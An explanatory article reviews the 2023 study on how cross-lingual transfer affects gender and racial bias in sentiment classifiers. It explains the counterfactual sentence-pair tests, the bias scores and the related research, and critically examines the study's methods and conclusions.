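# "Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis" (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023)

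## Why a sentiment model trained on other languages might carry their biases

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023) found that a sentiment analysis system is usually more biased by gender or race when engineers build it from a multilingual model and English training examples, instead of from data in the language where they will use it. The study tested systems in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English, and found racial bias to be much more common than gender bias.

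Sentiment analysis means predicting how positive or negative a text is. Companies use it on product reviews, survey answers and social media posts, often as one part of a larger application. The 2023 study uses a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In the study, a classifier is biased if it systematically gives different scores to sentences that differ only in whether they are about a woman or a man, or about a racial minority or the majority. A biased classifier can associate a group with negative sentiment, and its predictions can become less reliable for texts that mention that group. How serious the harm is depends on what the larger application does with the score.

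### The choice an engineer faces

Sentiment classifiers of this kind learn in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict missing words in large amounts of unlabelled text, such as Wikipedia and web pages. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small output layer, which here picks a score from 1 to 5, and train the network further on examples labelled for the task. Reviews suit this well because the customer's rating serves as the label.

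Unlabelled text is fairly easy to find, but only a handful of languages have large amounts of labelled text. *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) provides 200,000 training reviews in each of six languages: English, Japanese, German, French, Spanish and Chinese. An engineer who needs a classifier for some other language (the target language) can pay people to label examples and build a monolingual model, which is pre-trained and fine-tuned only in that language. Alternatively, the engineer can build a zero-shot model by pre-training on text in many languages, fine-tuning on English labels, and applying the model to the target language, on the assumption that a model which has learned some Japanese and has learned to rate English reviews can also rate Japanese ones. To separate the effect of the multilingual text from that of the English labels, Goldfarb-Tarrant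 and colleagues also built an intermediate model, with multilingual pre-training but target-language labels. They did not test the common compromise of adding a few target-language labels to the English ones, because the zero-shot case makes it easier to identify what caused a change in bias.

Training without labels in the target language is known to reduce accuracy. Keung and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a version of Google's BERT language model pre-trained on many languages, and measured how often it predicted the exact star rating. It was right on 62.0% of German reviews when trained with German labels and 48.1% when trained with only English labels. For Japanese, the equivalent figures were 57.2% and 39.0%. Guessing would give 20%. Increasing the number of English reviews from 50,000 to 200,000 raised the average over the other five languages only from 43.2% to 44.0%. Even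 these zero-shot figures are slightly inflated, because Keung and colleagues used labelled reviews in the target language to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

### Reasons to expect imported bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspected that training a sentiment model on other languages, which reduces the need for labelled data in the target language, might also make it more biased. One reason was that a word and its translation can have different connotations. In their example, the English "foreigner" and the Japanese *gaijin* mean roughly the same thing, but the Japanese word is more negative. A model that has learned from English reviews how to treat "foreigner" might wrongly treat *gaijin* the same way.

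Some people hear *gaijin* as pejorative and others as neutral, and a model that carried the milder tone of "foreigner" into Japanese would, if anything, score sentences about foreigners too positively. The mismatch in tone between the two words is therefore a reason to expect a different bias after transfer, but not necessarily a worse one. It is also unclear how far multilingual models treat translations as a single concept. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model produced different rates of stereotypes and different sentiment in English and Swahili. The paper argues that a model builds its representation of "a refugee" from the words that surround the term in each language. It studied how models complete text, which is quite different from classifying sentiment after training on labelled English reviews, but its result is evidence against the idea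 that a bias transfers unchanged.

The other reason is grammatical gender. In languages with gender agreement, other words change form to match a noun's gender. In Spanish, for example, "the small boy" is *el niño pequeño* and "the small girl" is *la niña pequeña*. Nouns for inanimate things have genders too. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, give the Italian words *viaggio* (journey, masculine) and *gita* (trip, feminine). *Viaggio* tends to appear near *lungo* and *gita* near *lunga*, both meaning "long". Language models learn what a word means from the words around it, so agreement makes their representations of the two nouns less similar, although the meanings are close.

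Gonen and colleagues measured the effect in word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. They compared 529 pairs of nouns for inanimate things. In Italian, the average similarity was 0.442 for pairs of the same gender and 0.385 for pairs of different gender, a gap of 0.057. The gap was only 0.009 for the English translations, whose nouns have no grammatical gender. In German the gap was 0.076, compared with 0.043 for the English translations.

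McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, compared this effect with the stereotype that associates men with careers and women with family. They trained embeddings on film and television subtitles in four languages. In German and Spanish, the association of masculine nouns with male words and feminine nouns with female words had an effect size of 1.9. The career stereotype in German had an effect size of 0.85, which was not statistically significant. The stereotype was reliable only in English and Dutch, whose nouns have no masculine and feminine classes.

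Neither study shows that agreement makes a system treat *people* worse. For that step, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues relied on Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. Orgad and colleagues trained English models on two tasks, with and without various methods for reducing bias, and measured how easily a second, small classifier could predict gender from each model's internal representations. Models whose representations made gender easier to predict tended to have more biased output. The correlation was high for working out whom a pronoun refers to and lower for predicting a person's occupation from a biography.

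An experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests why the lower figure may understate the link. They removed training biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. This reduced the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's accuracy gap between women and men from 0.76 to 0.32. However, gender was still about as easy to extract from the model's representations, so a new output layer could use it. When they retrained only the final layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

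"Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis" uses these findings to predict how multilingual pre-training will affect gender bias, compared with monolingual pre-training. A target language without gender agreement (Japanese, Chinese and, for the paper's purposes, English) should show more bias, because the model picks up gender information from languages that have agreement. A target language with agreement (German or Spanish) should show less, presumably because text from other languages dilutes its own strong signal. The inference is fairly bold, since it extends from inanimate nouns to people, from fixed word embeddings to a newer kind of model, and from two English tasks to sentiment analysis in five languages. But it gives a direction for each language, so the results could have refuted it.

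Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez did not expect racial bias to transfer between languages, because the racial groups that face prejudice differ from country to country, whereas women are the minoritised group everywhere. A model should learn little from English text about attitudes to Okinawans in Japan, for example. They therefore expected zero-shot models to have no more racial bias than monolingual ones, but they were wrong.

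### What earlier studies had found

There was also reason to expect a model with more pre-training data to be *less* biased. A companion paper, *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), introduced the non-English test sentences that the later study reuses, and measured how pre-training affects bias within one language. It compared a monolingual BERT model with a classifier that had no pre-training, using the same Amazon reviews for both. The pre-trained model had lower average bias in every language, for both gender and race. The kind of error also changed. When a sentence mentioned a minority, the German classifier without pre-training tended to change its rating from very positive to very negative, while the pre-trained one more often changed it from neutral to negative.

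It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from pre-training, because the comparison changed the type of model as well as the data. The classifier without pre-training was a support vector machine, a much simpler method, and it used a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but ignores their order. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater stability that comes from more data. If that were the full explanation, multilingual pre-training, which uses even more data, should help too.

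Earlier research had found that aligning word embeddings across languages can change their gender bias. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) studied embeddings for English, Spanish, German and French. Aligning embeddings means mapping one language's words into another's space so that translations land near each other. For 257 pairs of occupation words, such as the Spanish *doctor* and *doctora*, they compared the masculine form's distance from male words like "he" with the feminine form's distance from female words. Their bias score is the average difference between the two distances, so zero means perfect symmetry. Mapping Spanish into the English space raised its score from 0.0803 to 0.0889. German and French scores also rose, though not significantly. Mapping English into the Spanish space lowered the English score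 from 0.0830 to 0.0639.

These numbers seem to conflict with the prediction about gender agreement, which was that mixing with Spanish should make English more biased and mixing with English should make Spanish less biased. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in both cases. Their results may still be compatible with the prediction, because they mapped finished embeddings onto each other instead of pre-training one model on all the languages together, and their score measures symmetry, not sentiment. Grammar also may not be the cause of their results, since mapping English into the space of Turkish, which has no grammatical gender and a single pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", lowered the English score further, to 0.0592, although the alignment with Turkish was poor.

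Zhao and colleagues then collected short biographies from the web, removed names and gendered words such as pronouns, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between men and women, averaged over occupations. When they transferred a classifier from English to Spanish using gender-balanced training data, the gap was 7.97 percentage points if the Spanish embeddings lay in the English space, and between 4.07 and 4.87 if they lay in a Spanish, German or French space. They also repeated the task with multilingual BERT, and these runs are the closest to the 2023 study.

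| Target language | Gap with target-language training (points) | Gap after transfer from English (points) | Overall accuracy, without and with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.16 | 5.48 | 67.9%, 66.6% |
| German | 4.89 | 7.51 | 72.7%, 76.2% |
| French | 8.75 | 8.97 | 79.2%, 76.5% |

The gap widened in all three languages, though the French change is too small to draw conclusions from. This was not zero-shot transfer. Zhao and colleagues describe training on English and then fine-tuning on a random 20% of the target-language biographies, except in German, where they had only 12,976 and used them all. German showed the largest increase, which is surprising because one would expect fine-tuning on the full set of German examples to override what the model had learned from the English ones.

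The two gap columns may differ because they describe different tasks, and this needs to be ruled out first. For the transfer runs, Zhao and colleagues kept only occupations common to all the languages and evened out how often each occurred. That could explain the rise in German accuracy, but so could a real benefit from the English data. Every model in the comparison also starts from multilingual BERT, so the comparison can suggest that English labels add bias, but it can't show whether multilingual pre-training does.

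Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez write in their introduction that they know of no earlier work on how cross-lingual transfer affects bias. That is too strong, because Zhao and colleagues had studied this three years before. The 2023 study cites their paper, but only for its results on embeddings. The conclusion of the 2023 study claims only to be the first on sentiment analysis, which Zhao and colleagues' experiments on biographies don't contradict. Those experiments also left open how racial bias behaves under transfer and what happens when there are no target-language labels.

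Goldfarb-Tarrant's doctoral thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing* (2024), which Lopez and Ross supervised, again reports that monolingual transfer "generally improves fairness", while multilingual transfer "often exacerbates fairness problems" and calls for care. These findings rest on different baselines. The companion paper compared monolingual models with classifiers that had no pre-training, while the EMNLP study compared zero-shot models with monolingual ones. A zero-shot model could therefore be more biased than a monolingual model but less biased than a simple classifier with no pre-training, which may be the alternative in a language with few resources.

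## How to test a sentiment model for bias with paired sentences

To compare the bias of a monolingual model and a zero-shot model, an engineer can give both the same counterfactual pairs, such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating". The sentences in a pair differ only in the word that marks a person's gender, race or origin, so any difference between the scores a model gives them must come from that word. Nobody has to label the sentences, because the test measures only whether the two scores match, not whether they are right.

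### The English templates

The English sentences in the 2023 study come from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). Kiritchenko and Mohammad built them from eleven templates, which are short sentences with gaps. Seven templates have a gap for a person and another for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with (person) was (emotion word)". The other four have no emotion word, as in "I saw (person) in the market".

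They filled the person gap in 60 ways. Twenty are gendered phrases that form ten pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". The other 40 are first names, half of them associated with African Americans (Latisha, Jamel) and half with European Americans (Heather, Frank). For the emotion gap they chose words for anger, fear, joy and sadness of varying intensity, such as "annoyed" and "furious". The combinations make 8,640 sentences.

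Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the sentences on 219 systems that teams had entered in a 2018 competition on detecting emotion in tweets. The teams ran their systems on the sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose. Of the 36 systems that predicted how positive a tweet was, 29 gave significantly higher scores to sentences with European American names, and four to sentences with African American names. For gender, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women and nine to sentences about men. The gender gaps were slightly larger in the sentences without emotion words, perhaps because the systems had little other information to use.

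### Adapting the templates to four more languages

For their companion paper, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues worked with native speakers to translate the templates into German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The Japanese translator had professional experience, and the other three had training in linguistics. Developing the process took about a week, and translation took about four hours per language. Labelling thousands of reviews takes much longer, so a team without the budget for training labels in its target language can probably still pay for a bias test.

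Grammar required several changes to the templates. German needed forms for three genders and for grammatical case. For example, "the Turk" is *der Türke* as the subject of a sentence but *dem Türken* after *mit* ("with"). Spanish needed masculine, feminine and plural forms, and the right verb for each emotion, because some emotions go only with "to be" and others only with "to have". Japanese needed separate active and passive forms. Chinese needed no special grammatical changes, but a literal translation could still sound odd. The English "found herself in a terrifying situation" has a reflexive pronoun that Chinese would not use there, so the Chinese template is closer to "she went through a terrifying event". Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then reviewed 200 generated sentences per language, corrected the templates and word lists, and repeated the review.

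Some Spanish pairs also differ in more than one word because of gender agreement. "Angry" is *enfadado* for a man and *enfadada* for a woman, so a pair about how somebody feels can differ in both the word for the person and the adjective. The companion paper describes its pairs as differing in one word, which is true of English but can't always be true of Spanish. A Spanish model may therefore get two clues to a person's gender, instead of the one an English model gets.

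| Language | Gender pairs | Race or origin pairs | Minoritised groups in the race or origin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,200 | 5,236 | Jews, Roma, Sinti, Arabs, Muslims, Sorbs, Poles, Romanians, Turks, Kazakhs, Kurds, Russians, Syrians, Iraqis, Afghans, Vietnamese |
| Spanish | 4,240 | 6,360 | Immigrants, identified by first name |
| Japanese | 3,340 | 2,004 | Chinese, Koreans, Okinawans, and foreigners in general |
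| Chinese | 4,928 | None | None |
| English | 2,880 | 5,760 | African Americans, identified by first name |

The German groups come from a United Nations report on racism and from official information on minorities and immigration. The Japanese groups come from sociological reference works. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had no equivalent resources for Chinese, so they tested only gender bias in that language.

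The English counts appear to be of sentences rather than pairs. Each of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 20 gendered phrases and 40 names occurs in 144 sentences, which gives exactly 2,880 and 5,760 sentences. Matching those one to one would give half as many pairs. If Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted the other languages the same way, those figures should be halved too.

### From pairs to a bias score

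The aggregate bias score is the average difference between the two scores in a pair:

bias = (1/N) × Σ [R(aᵢ) − R(bᵢ)]

N is the number of pairs and R is the model's score for a sentence, a whole number from 1 to 5. In pair i, aᵢ is the sentence about the privileged group and bᵢ is the sentence about the minoritised group. The result ranges from −4 to 4. A positive result means the model rates the minoritised group more negatively, and a negative result means the reverse.

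Women always count as the minoritised group, so a model that rates sentences about women more positively than matching sentences about men gets a negative gender score. Negative scores are fairly common in sentiment analysis. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that models can associate men with violence and aggression as well as with competence, whereas in a task like predicting occupations the bias is usually against women.

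Averages can hide a lot. Suppose that three models each score 100 pairs, and that the two scores match except in these cases:

| Pairs whose scores differ | Calculation | Aggregate bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 where the minoritised group scores one point lower | (12 × 1) / 100 | 0.12 |
| 3 where the minoritised group scores four points lower | (3 × 4) / 100 | 0.12 |
| 10 where it scores two points lower, 10 where it scores two points higher | (10 × 2 − 10 × 2) / 100 | 0 |

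The first two models have the same score but could affect people differently. If a company's software sends every message with a score of 1 to a complaints team, twelve drops from 4 to 3 don't change where any message goes, while three drops from 5 to 1 send three satisfied customers' messages to that team by mistake. The model with a score of zero still changes its rating in a fifth of the pairs because of a word that should not matter.

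Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore also make a contingency table for each model. Its rows show the privileged sentence's score and its columns the minoritised sentence's score, both running from 1 to 5, and each cell holds the number of pairs with that combination. Pairs with equal scores lie on the diagonal, those in which the minoritised group does worse lie below it, and those in which the privileged group does worse lie above it. The twelve small drops would appear just below the diagonal and the three large ones in the bottom left corner. The model with a score of zero would have ten pairs on each side of the diagonal, two cells away from it.

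In the 2023 study, these tables showed that similar aggregate scores came from very different errors. They are printed as shaded grids with a different colour scale for each model, so readers can compare the pattern of errors but not their number. An engineer running the test should keep the raw counts. The tables also omit each sentence's true sentiment, so they can't show which of two unequal scores is wrong.

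### The 3% band

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shade a band on their plots for differences of up to 3% of the scale. They include it for context, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad had found average differences of 3% or less. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of four points, so 3% is 0.12, the score of the first two models above.

This makes the band look more like a benchmark than it is. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the differences in each direction separately. In the aggregate bias score, differences in opposite directions offset each other, so the score would generally be smaller for the same system. Among the 29 systems that favoured European American names, the pairs that favoured those names differed by an average of only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The net difference can't be larger than that, so it would be at most 0.044 on a five-point scale. A model inside the band could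 therefore have more than twice the net racial bias of a typical English system from 2018, though the comparison is rough because those systems gave continuous scores to tweets.

In the companion paper, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the 3% band an arbitrary choice made to keep the plots readable. They point out that what counts as "no bias" depends on the application, and that a value inside the band may still be unacceptable.

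### What else can change the scores

The German and Japanese race pairs have a more serious problem. They usually compare a word for the minority with one that doesn't mention origin, such as *dem Türken* ("the Turkish man") with *ihm* ("him"). This also replaces a very common pronoun with a much rarer noun, so a model that lowered its score for any rare noun would seem biased against Turks.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left the majority group unnamed in the race pairs because people rarely name it, and phrases like "white people" occur mostly in particular settings. A pair that named both groups would therefore contain one unnatural sentence. They named both sides for gender because languages mark gender explicitly much more often. As a result, the race pairs in these two languages may pick up an effect of rare nouns that the gender pairs mostly avoid, which makes it hard to compare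 the size of racial and gender bias. Comparing two models on the same race pairs is safer, but only if both models handle rare nouns equally well.

Mentioning a person's origin can itself carry information. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) describes "reporting bias", the tendency to leave out what is obvious and mention what seems relevant or surprising, and reports signs that language models reproduce it for marginalised groups. A model may therefore have learned that texts which mention someone's nationality differ from texts which don't, whatever the nationality is. One way to check is to add pairs that compare *dem Schweizer* ("the Swiss man") or *dem Nachbarn* ("the neighbour") with *ihm*. If these phrases lower the score as much as *dem Türken* does, the gap between *dem Türken* and *ihm* probably has little to do with Turks.

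Names avoid this problem, because both sentences contain one, but a name signals several things at once, among which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues list race, gender, class, and place and period of birth. They therefore preferred words like "Korean" wherever they could, although such words sometimes mix up race and nationality. For Spanish they used names, because Salamanca and Pereira (2013) had linked particular names to migrants. That study was about the prestige and stigma of 60 names, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept that their own list partly mixes migration with class. A Spanish model that gives lower scores to sentences with the immigrant names might be reacting to either.

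The wording of the templates can also change the test's result. For *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 40 variants of the seven English templates with emotion words, each with nearly the same meaning as the original. For example, "The situation makes her feel angry" became "She is feeling angry due to the situation". They trained one English sentiment model and tested it for gender bias on each version. Thirteen of the 40 variants led to a different conclusion from the original template. In nine of these a significant bias in favour of men disappeared, in three such a bias appeared, and in one the direction of the bias reversed.

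So rewording often changed whether the test detected a bias, but hardly ever whom the bias favoured. Some of the changed results may be small shifts across the threshold for statistical significance. But engineers usually want to know which of two models is less biased, and rewording can affect that too. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made similar changes to two bias tests for other language tasks. In one of them, negating the verbs ("did not buy" for "bought") reduced a model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and switched its rank with another model.

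Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend testing several paraphrases of each template, which would also help with the statistics. Even when there are thousands of pairs, they all come from a few templates and short word lists. Pairs built from the same template are likely to behave alike, so a confidence interval that treats every pair as independent will be too narrow.

A model may also change its output after almost any edit. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Goldfarb-Tarrant worked on, tested for this in four models that rank résumés by how well they match a job advertisement. When the researchers changed the name on each résumé to one associated with a different gender or race, an average of 45.75% of the résumés in the top five dropped out. But the models were about as sensitive when the new name came from the same group, such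 as when one white woman's name replaced another's. Typos and changes in spacing also removed many résumés, though usually fewer than name changes did. For one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of the top five.

With that same model, changing men's names to women's removed 63.28% of the top five, while the opposite change removed only 27.93%. Instability alone should have produced similar figures, so it did not explain everything.

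Ranking résumés is a different task from rating sentiment, and a tiny change in a score can push a résumé out of the top five. Random changes also affect the aggregate bias score less, because rises and falls tend to cancel out over many pairs, but in the contingency table they move pairs off the diagonal on both sides. The hiring results are therefore a good reason to add control edits to a sentiment test. An engineer could replace Heather with Nancy, or add a typo, and make a second contingency table from those pairs. If it looks much like the table for race, the changes in the race table are mostly due to the model's instability. If the race table has many more pairs below the diagonal, that is much better evidence of racial bias.

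All of these problems can make a fair model look biased, and some can also hide a real bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that their tests can detect specific biases but can't rule out others, and that a system could show no bias on their sentences and still cause harm. The tests treat gender as binary, for example. The translators came from Japan, Germany, Spain and mainland China, so a good result in Spanish may not hold for Mexican or Argentinian Spanish. The sentences are also much simpler than real text. As Kiritchenko and Mohammad note, a longer sentence can contain several words associated with a gender, which together may change the score more than a single word does.

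## How to find where added bias comes from, and what the study found

A zero-shot model differs from a monolingual one in both its pre-training text and its labels, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference added bias. The intermediate model combines multilingual pre-training with target-language labels, so it differs from each of the others in only one way. The multilingual pre-training is responsible if the intermediate model is more biased than the monolingual one, and the English labels are responsible if the zero-shot model is more biased than the intermediate one.

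Suppose the monolingual model has an aggregate bias score of 0.02, the intermediate model 0.15 and the zero-shot model 0.09. Pre-training has added 0.13 and the English labels have removed 0.06. Without the intermediate model, the engineer would see only the net increase of 0.07. They might pay for target-language labels to fine-tune the same multilingual model, which would raise the score from 0.09 to 0.15.

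### The models and their training data

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wanted to imitate normal engineering practice, so they started from publicly available versions of BERT instead of pre-training their own.

| Model | Pre-training text | Labelled reviews | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Target language | 200,000 in the target language | 110 million |
| Intermediate | Many languages | 200,000 in the target language | 179 million |
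| Zero-shot | Many languages | About 2.2 million in English | 179 million |

The target-language reviews come from the Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus. For the zero-shot model, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues combined the English part of that corpus with 2 million reviews from a larger collection of American Amazon reviews. In the larger collection, 73% of reviews had one or five stars, so they discarded reviews until every rating was equally common, as in the other training sets. They used the same zero-shot model for all five languages because its training doesn't depend on the target language.

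Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez trained each model five times from different random starting points (seeds) and took the majority vote of the five versions on each sentence. In early experiments, bias had varied substantially between seeds, although all the versions were about equally good at rating reviews. Voting reduces this variation but also hides how large it is. The paper's confidence intervals describe how much the score differences vary across sentence pairs, so they don't show how much the results might change with five new seeds. An engineer repeating the test should also calculate the bias of each version separately. If bias differs as much among the five versions of one model as it does between the monolingual and zero-shot models, the comparison is weak evidence that cross-lingual transfer changed the bias.

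### Nine comparisons

The study tested gender bias in five languages and racial or anti-immigrant bias in four, giving nine comparisons between monolingual and zero-shot models.

| Test | Change in bias from monolingual to zero-shot | Main cause, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, gender | Increased | Multilingual pre-training |
| Chinese, gender | Increased | English labels |
| English, gender | Increased | Multilingual pre-training |
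| German, gender | Roughly unchanged | Multilingual pre-training |
| Spanish, gender | Roughly unchanged | Multilingual pre-training |
| German, race or origin | Increased | Multilingual pre-training |
| Spanish, origin | Increased | English labels |
| Japanese, race or origin | Unchanged | None given |
| English, race | Unchanged | None given |

Bias increased in five of the nine comparisons, and none showed a clear improvement. The abstract's claim that systems using cross-lingual transfer "usually" become more biased somewhat overstates this result. The results section is more accurate in describing zero-shot models as having equal or greater bias.

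The two English comparisons also don't represent the choice the study is about, because the "zero-shot" English model learned from English labels and did not have to transfer the task from another language. Bias increased in four of the seven non-English comparisons.

English is still useful as a control because only the number and source of the reviews change between its intermediate and zero-shot models. In the other four languages, the language of the labels also changes. The paper attributes most of the change in English gender bias to pre-training, which suggests that the extra reviews alone had a smaller effect.

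An increase in bias means the score moved further from zero, in either direction. In Japanese, for example, the monolingual model had almost no gender bias, while both multilingual models were significantly biased against men. An engineer who worried only about women receiving lower scores would not have considered this worse, but a system that rates complaints from men and women differently may still be unacceptable.

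Racial bias was more consistent. No model in any language had an average bias against the majority group. In German and Japanese, this may be partly because the test compares rare nouns with common pronouns. That explanation doesn't apply to the Spanish and English tests, which compare names with names.

### What the contingency tables show

For Japanese gender bias, the monolingual model gave the two sentences in a pair different scores in only a few cases, and these were spread evenly across the table. The intermediate model often scored one sentence neutral and the other positive or negative, but it did not score one positive and the other negative. The zero-shot model had a lower aggregate bias score than the intermediate model but made a different kind of error, giving too many sentences about women the highest score. The English labels therefore seem to have reduced the bias that came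 with the multilingual model and changed its form.

The Chinese monolingual model also had some gender bias, but its scores usually differed by only one point within a pair. The intermediate model was similar, with slightly larger errors. The zero-shot model's scores often jumped between the highest and lowest. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe its aggregate bias as similar in size to the monolingual model's but opposite in direction, so Chinese is a doubtful case among the five increases, at least on the aggregate score. The zero-shot model is still clearly the worse choice because its errors are much larger.

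German racial bias changed the most. The paper reports a huge increase from the monolingual to the intermediate model, which it attributes to the intermediate model wrongly giving sentences about minorities the lowest score. It cites the bottom row of the contingency table as evidence, but according to the table's labels, that row contains the pairs in which the majority sentence received the highest score. Pairs in which the minority sentence received the lowest score are in the left column. The two overlap only in the bottom left corner, so the model may have overrated sentences that don't mention origin as well as underrating those that do, which could be checked against the raw counts.

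In German, as in Japanese, the multilingual model was less biased when fine-tuned on English labels (the zero-shot model) than on target-language labels (the intermediate model). The German zero-shot model's pattern of errors was also closer to the monolingual model's. But it was still more biased than the monolingual model, and in many pairs it gave the majority version the highest score and the minority version the lowest.

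### Does gender agreement predict the change?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report that their prediction about gender agreement held in all five languages, with more gender bias after multilingual pre-training in Japanese, Chinese and English and less in German and Spanish. But elsewhere in the paper they describe gender bias in German and Spanish as unchanged, with a slightly lower average and a much wider confidence interval. They had already made the claim about all five languages in their May 2023 preprint and added this description only in the published version, which may explain the inconsistency.

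A small drop within a wide interval is weak evidence of a reduction, and the prediction depends heavily on German and Spanish. Japanese, Chinese and English would also show an increase if multilingual models had more gender bias in general, so only a real reduction in German and Spanish would favour the explanation based on grammar.

Chinese also fits the prediction poorly. The prediction is about pre-training, so the relevant models are the monolingual and intermediate ones, and in Chinese those two behaved similarly. The paper attributes the Chinese change to the English labels. Pre-training clearly changed gender bias in the predicted direction only in Japanese and English. Zhao and colleagues had also found the opposite pattern in word embeddings, though with a very different method. It therefore remains a hypothesis that agreement determines the direction of change.

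### Is multilingual pre-training the main cause?

The paper concludes that the increase in bias comes largely, though not entirely, from multilingual pre-training. It identifies pre-training as the main cause in five cases and the English labels in two. However, two of the five are German and Spanish gender bias, which hardly changed overall. Of the five cases in which bias did increase, the paper attributes three mainly to pre-training and two to the labels. Excluding English leaves two of each.

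The case for pre-training therefore depends mostly on the size of the German increase in racial bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call the German intermediate model a clear outlier "for reasons we could not discover". They suggest that how multilingual models divide words into pieces could matter, especially in a language like German, where words take many forms. If the multilingual model handles words such as *Türken* badly, a test that compares them with *ihm* could show a large racial bias that has little to do with attitudes in the pre-training text.

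The multilingual models also have 69 million more parameters than the monolingual ones. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the extra parameters come from a larger vocabulary and the rest of the network is the same size. BERT stores 768 numbers for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. The multilingual vocabulary has about 120,000 entries, compared with 30,000 to 32,000 for a monolingual one, and the extra 90,000 or so entries account for about 69 million parameters.

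The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, is a more serious problem. According to the paper's appendix, the multilingual models had a learning rate 100 times larger than the monolingual ones, and it decreased during training. Larger steps can produce quite a different model from the same data. It is also unclear which rate the intermediate models had, because the appendix's count of training runs includes them among the monolingual models. The larger rate would add a change in learning rate to the comparison meant to isolate pre-training, while the smaller rate would add one to the comparison meant to isolate the English labels.

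This was avoidable, because the settings for the monolingual models came from Keung and colleagues, who had used a learning rate of 0.0000008 to fine-tune *multilingual* BERT. An engineer repeating the comparison should use the same rate for all three models, or try several rates for each and check whether the bias scores change order. Fine-tuning another zero-shot model on only 200,000 English reviews would similarly separate the effect of the labels' language from the effect of their number.

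The paper also doesn't report how accurate the zero-shot model is in the target languages. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both wrong predictions and missed cases, is 0.69, but it was measured on American reviews. The monolingual models score between 0.56 and 0.65 on reviews in their own languages. We can't tell from these figures how much accuracy the zero-shot model loses from English to Japanese.

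The loss of accuracy could be large. When Keung and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on English reviews and tested it on Chinese ones, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 stars, the largest error of the five languages they tested. Training on Chinese reviews reduced this to 0.58. A model that often misjudges Chinese text might well jump between extreme scores when one word changes, as the Chinese zero-shot model did, even if it learned nothing about gender from English reviews. Low accuracy can also hide bias, because a model that gives every sentence a 3 has a bias score of zero. An engineer should therefore measure accuracy on a few hundred labelled examples in the target language before interpreting a difference in bias.

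### Studies that pre-trained their own models

Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, avoided some of these problems by pre-training BERT models themselves. They used Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew, with the same number for each language. They trained one model per language, one on all five languages together, and one on a smaller mixture with as much text as each monolingual model was trained on. They then fine-tuned every model on labels in the target language. Comparing these models is like comparing the monolingual and intermediate models in the EMNLP study, but with much closer control over the pre-training text.

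To test the effect of the labels, Levy and colleagues fine-tuned the public multilingual BERT on either one language or all five. The five-language training data included target-language labels, unlike in zero-shot transfer, which uses English labels instead.

They also measured bias differently. They made a version of each test sentence for every group in a category, such as "Black", "White" and "Asian", and calculated the standard deviation, across versions, of the model's predicted probability that the sentence was positive. The average of these standard deviations is zero if the model treats the groups alike and rises as its predictions for them diverge, regardless of which group does worse. These sentences also name the majority group, so they avoid the comparison between a noun and a pronoun that complicates the German and Japanese race tests.

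Levy and colleagues reported results for race, religion and nationality in each of the five languages, with separate scores for sentences about women and men, which makes 30 comparisons. After multilingual pre-training, 14 scores rose, 15 fell and one stayed the same. All six Italian scores rose, while five of the six English ones fell. After multilingual fine-tuning, 26 of the 30 rose. For nationality in Hebrew sentences about women, for example, the score rose from 0.078 to 0.202.

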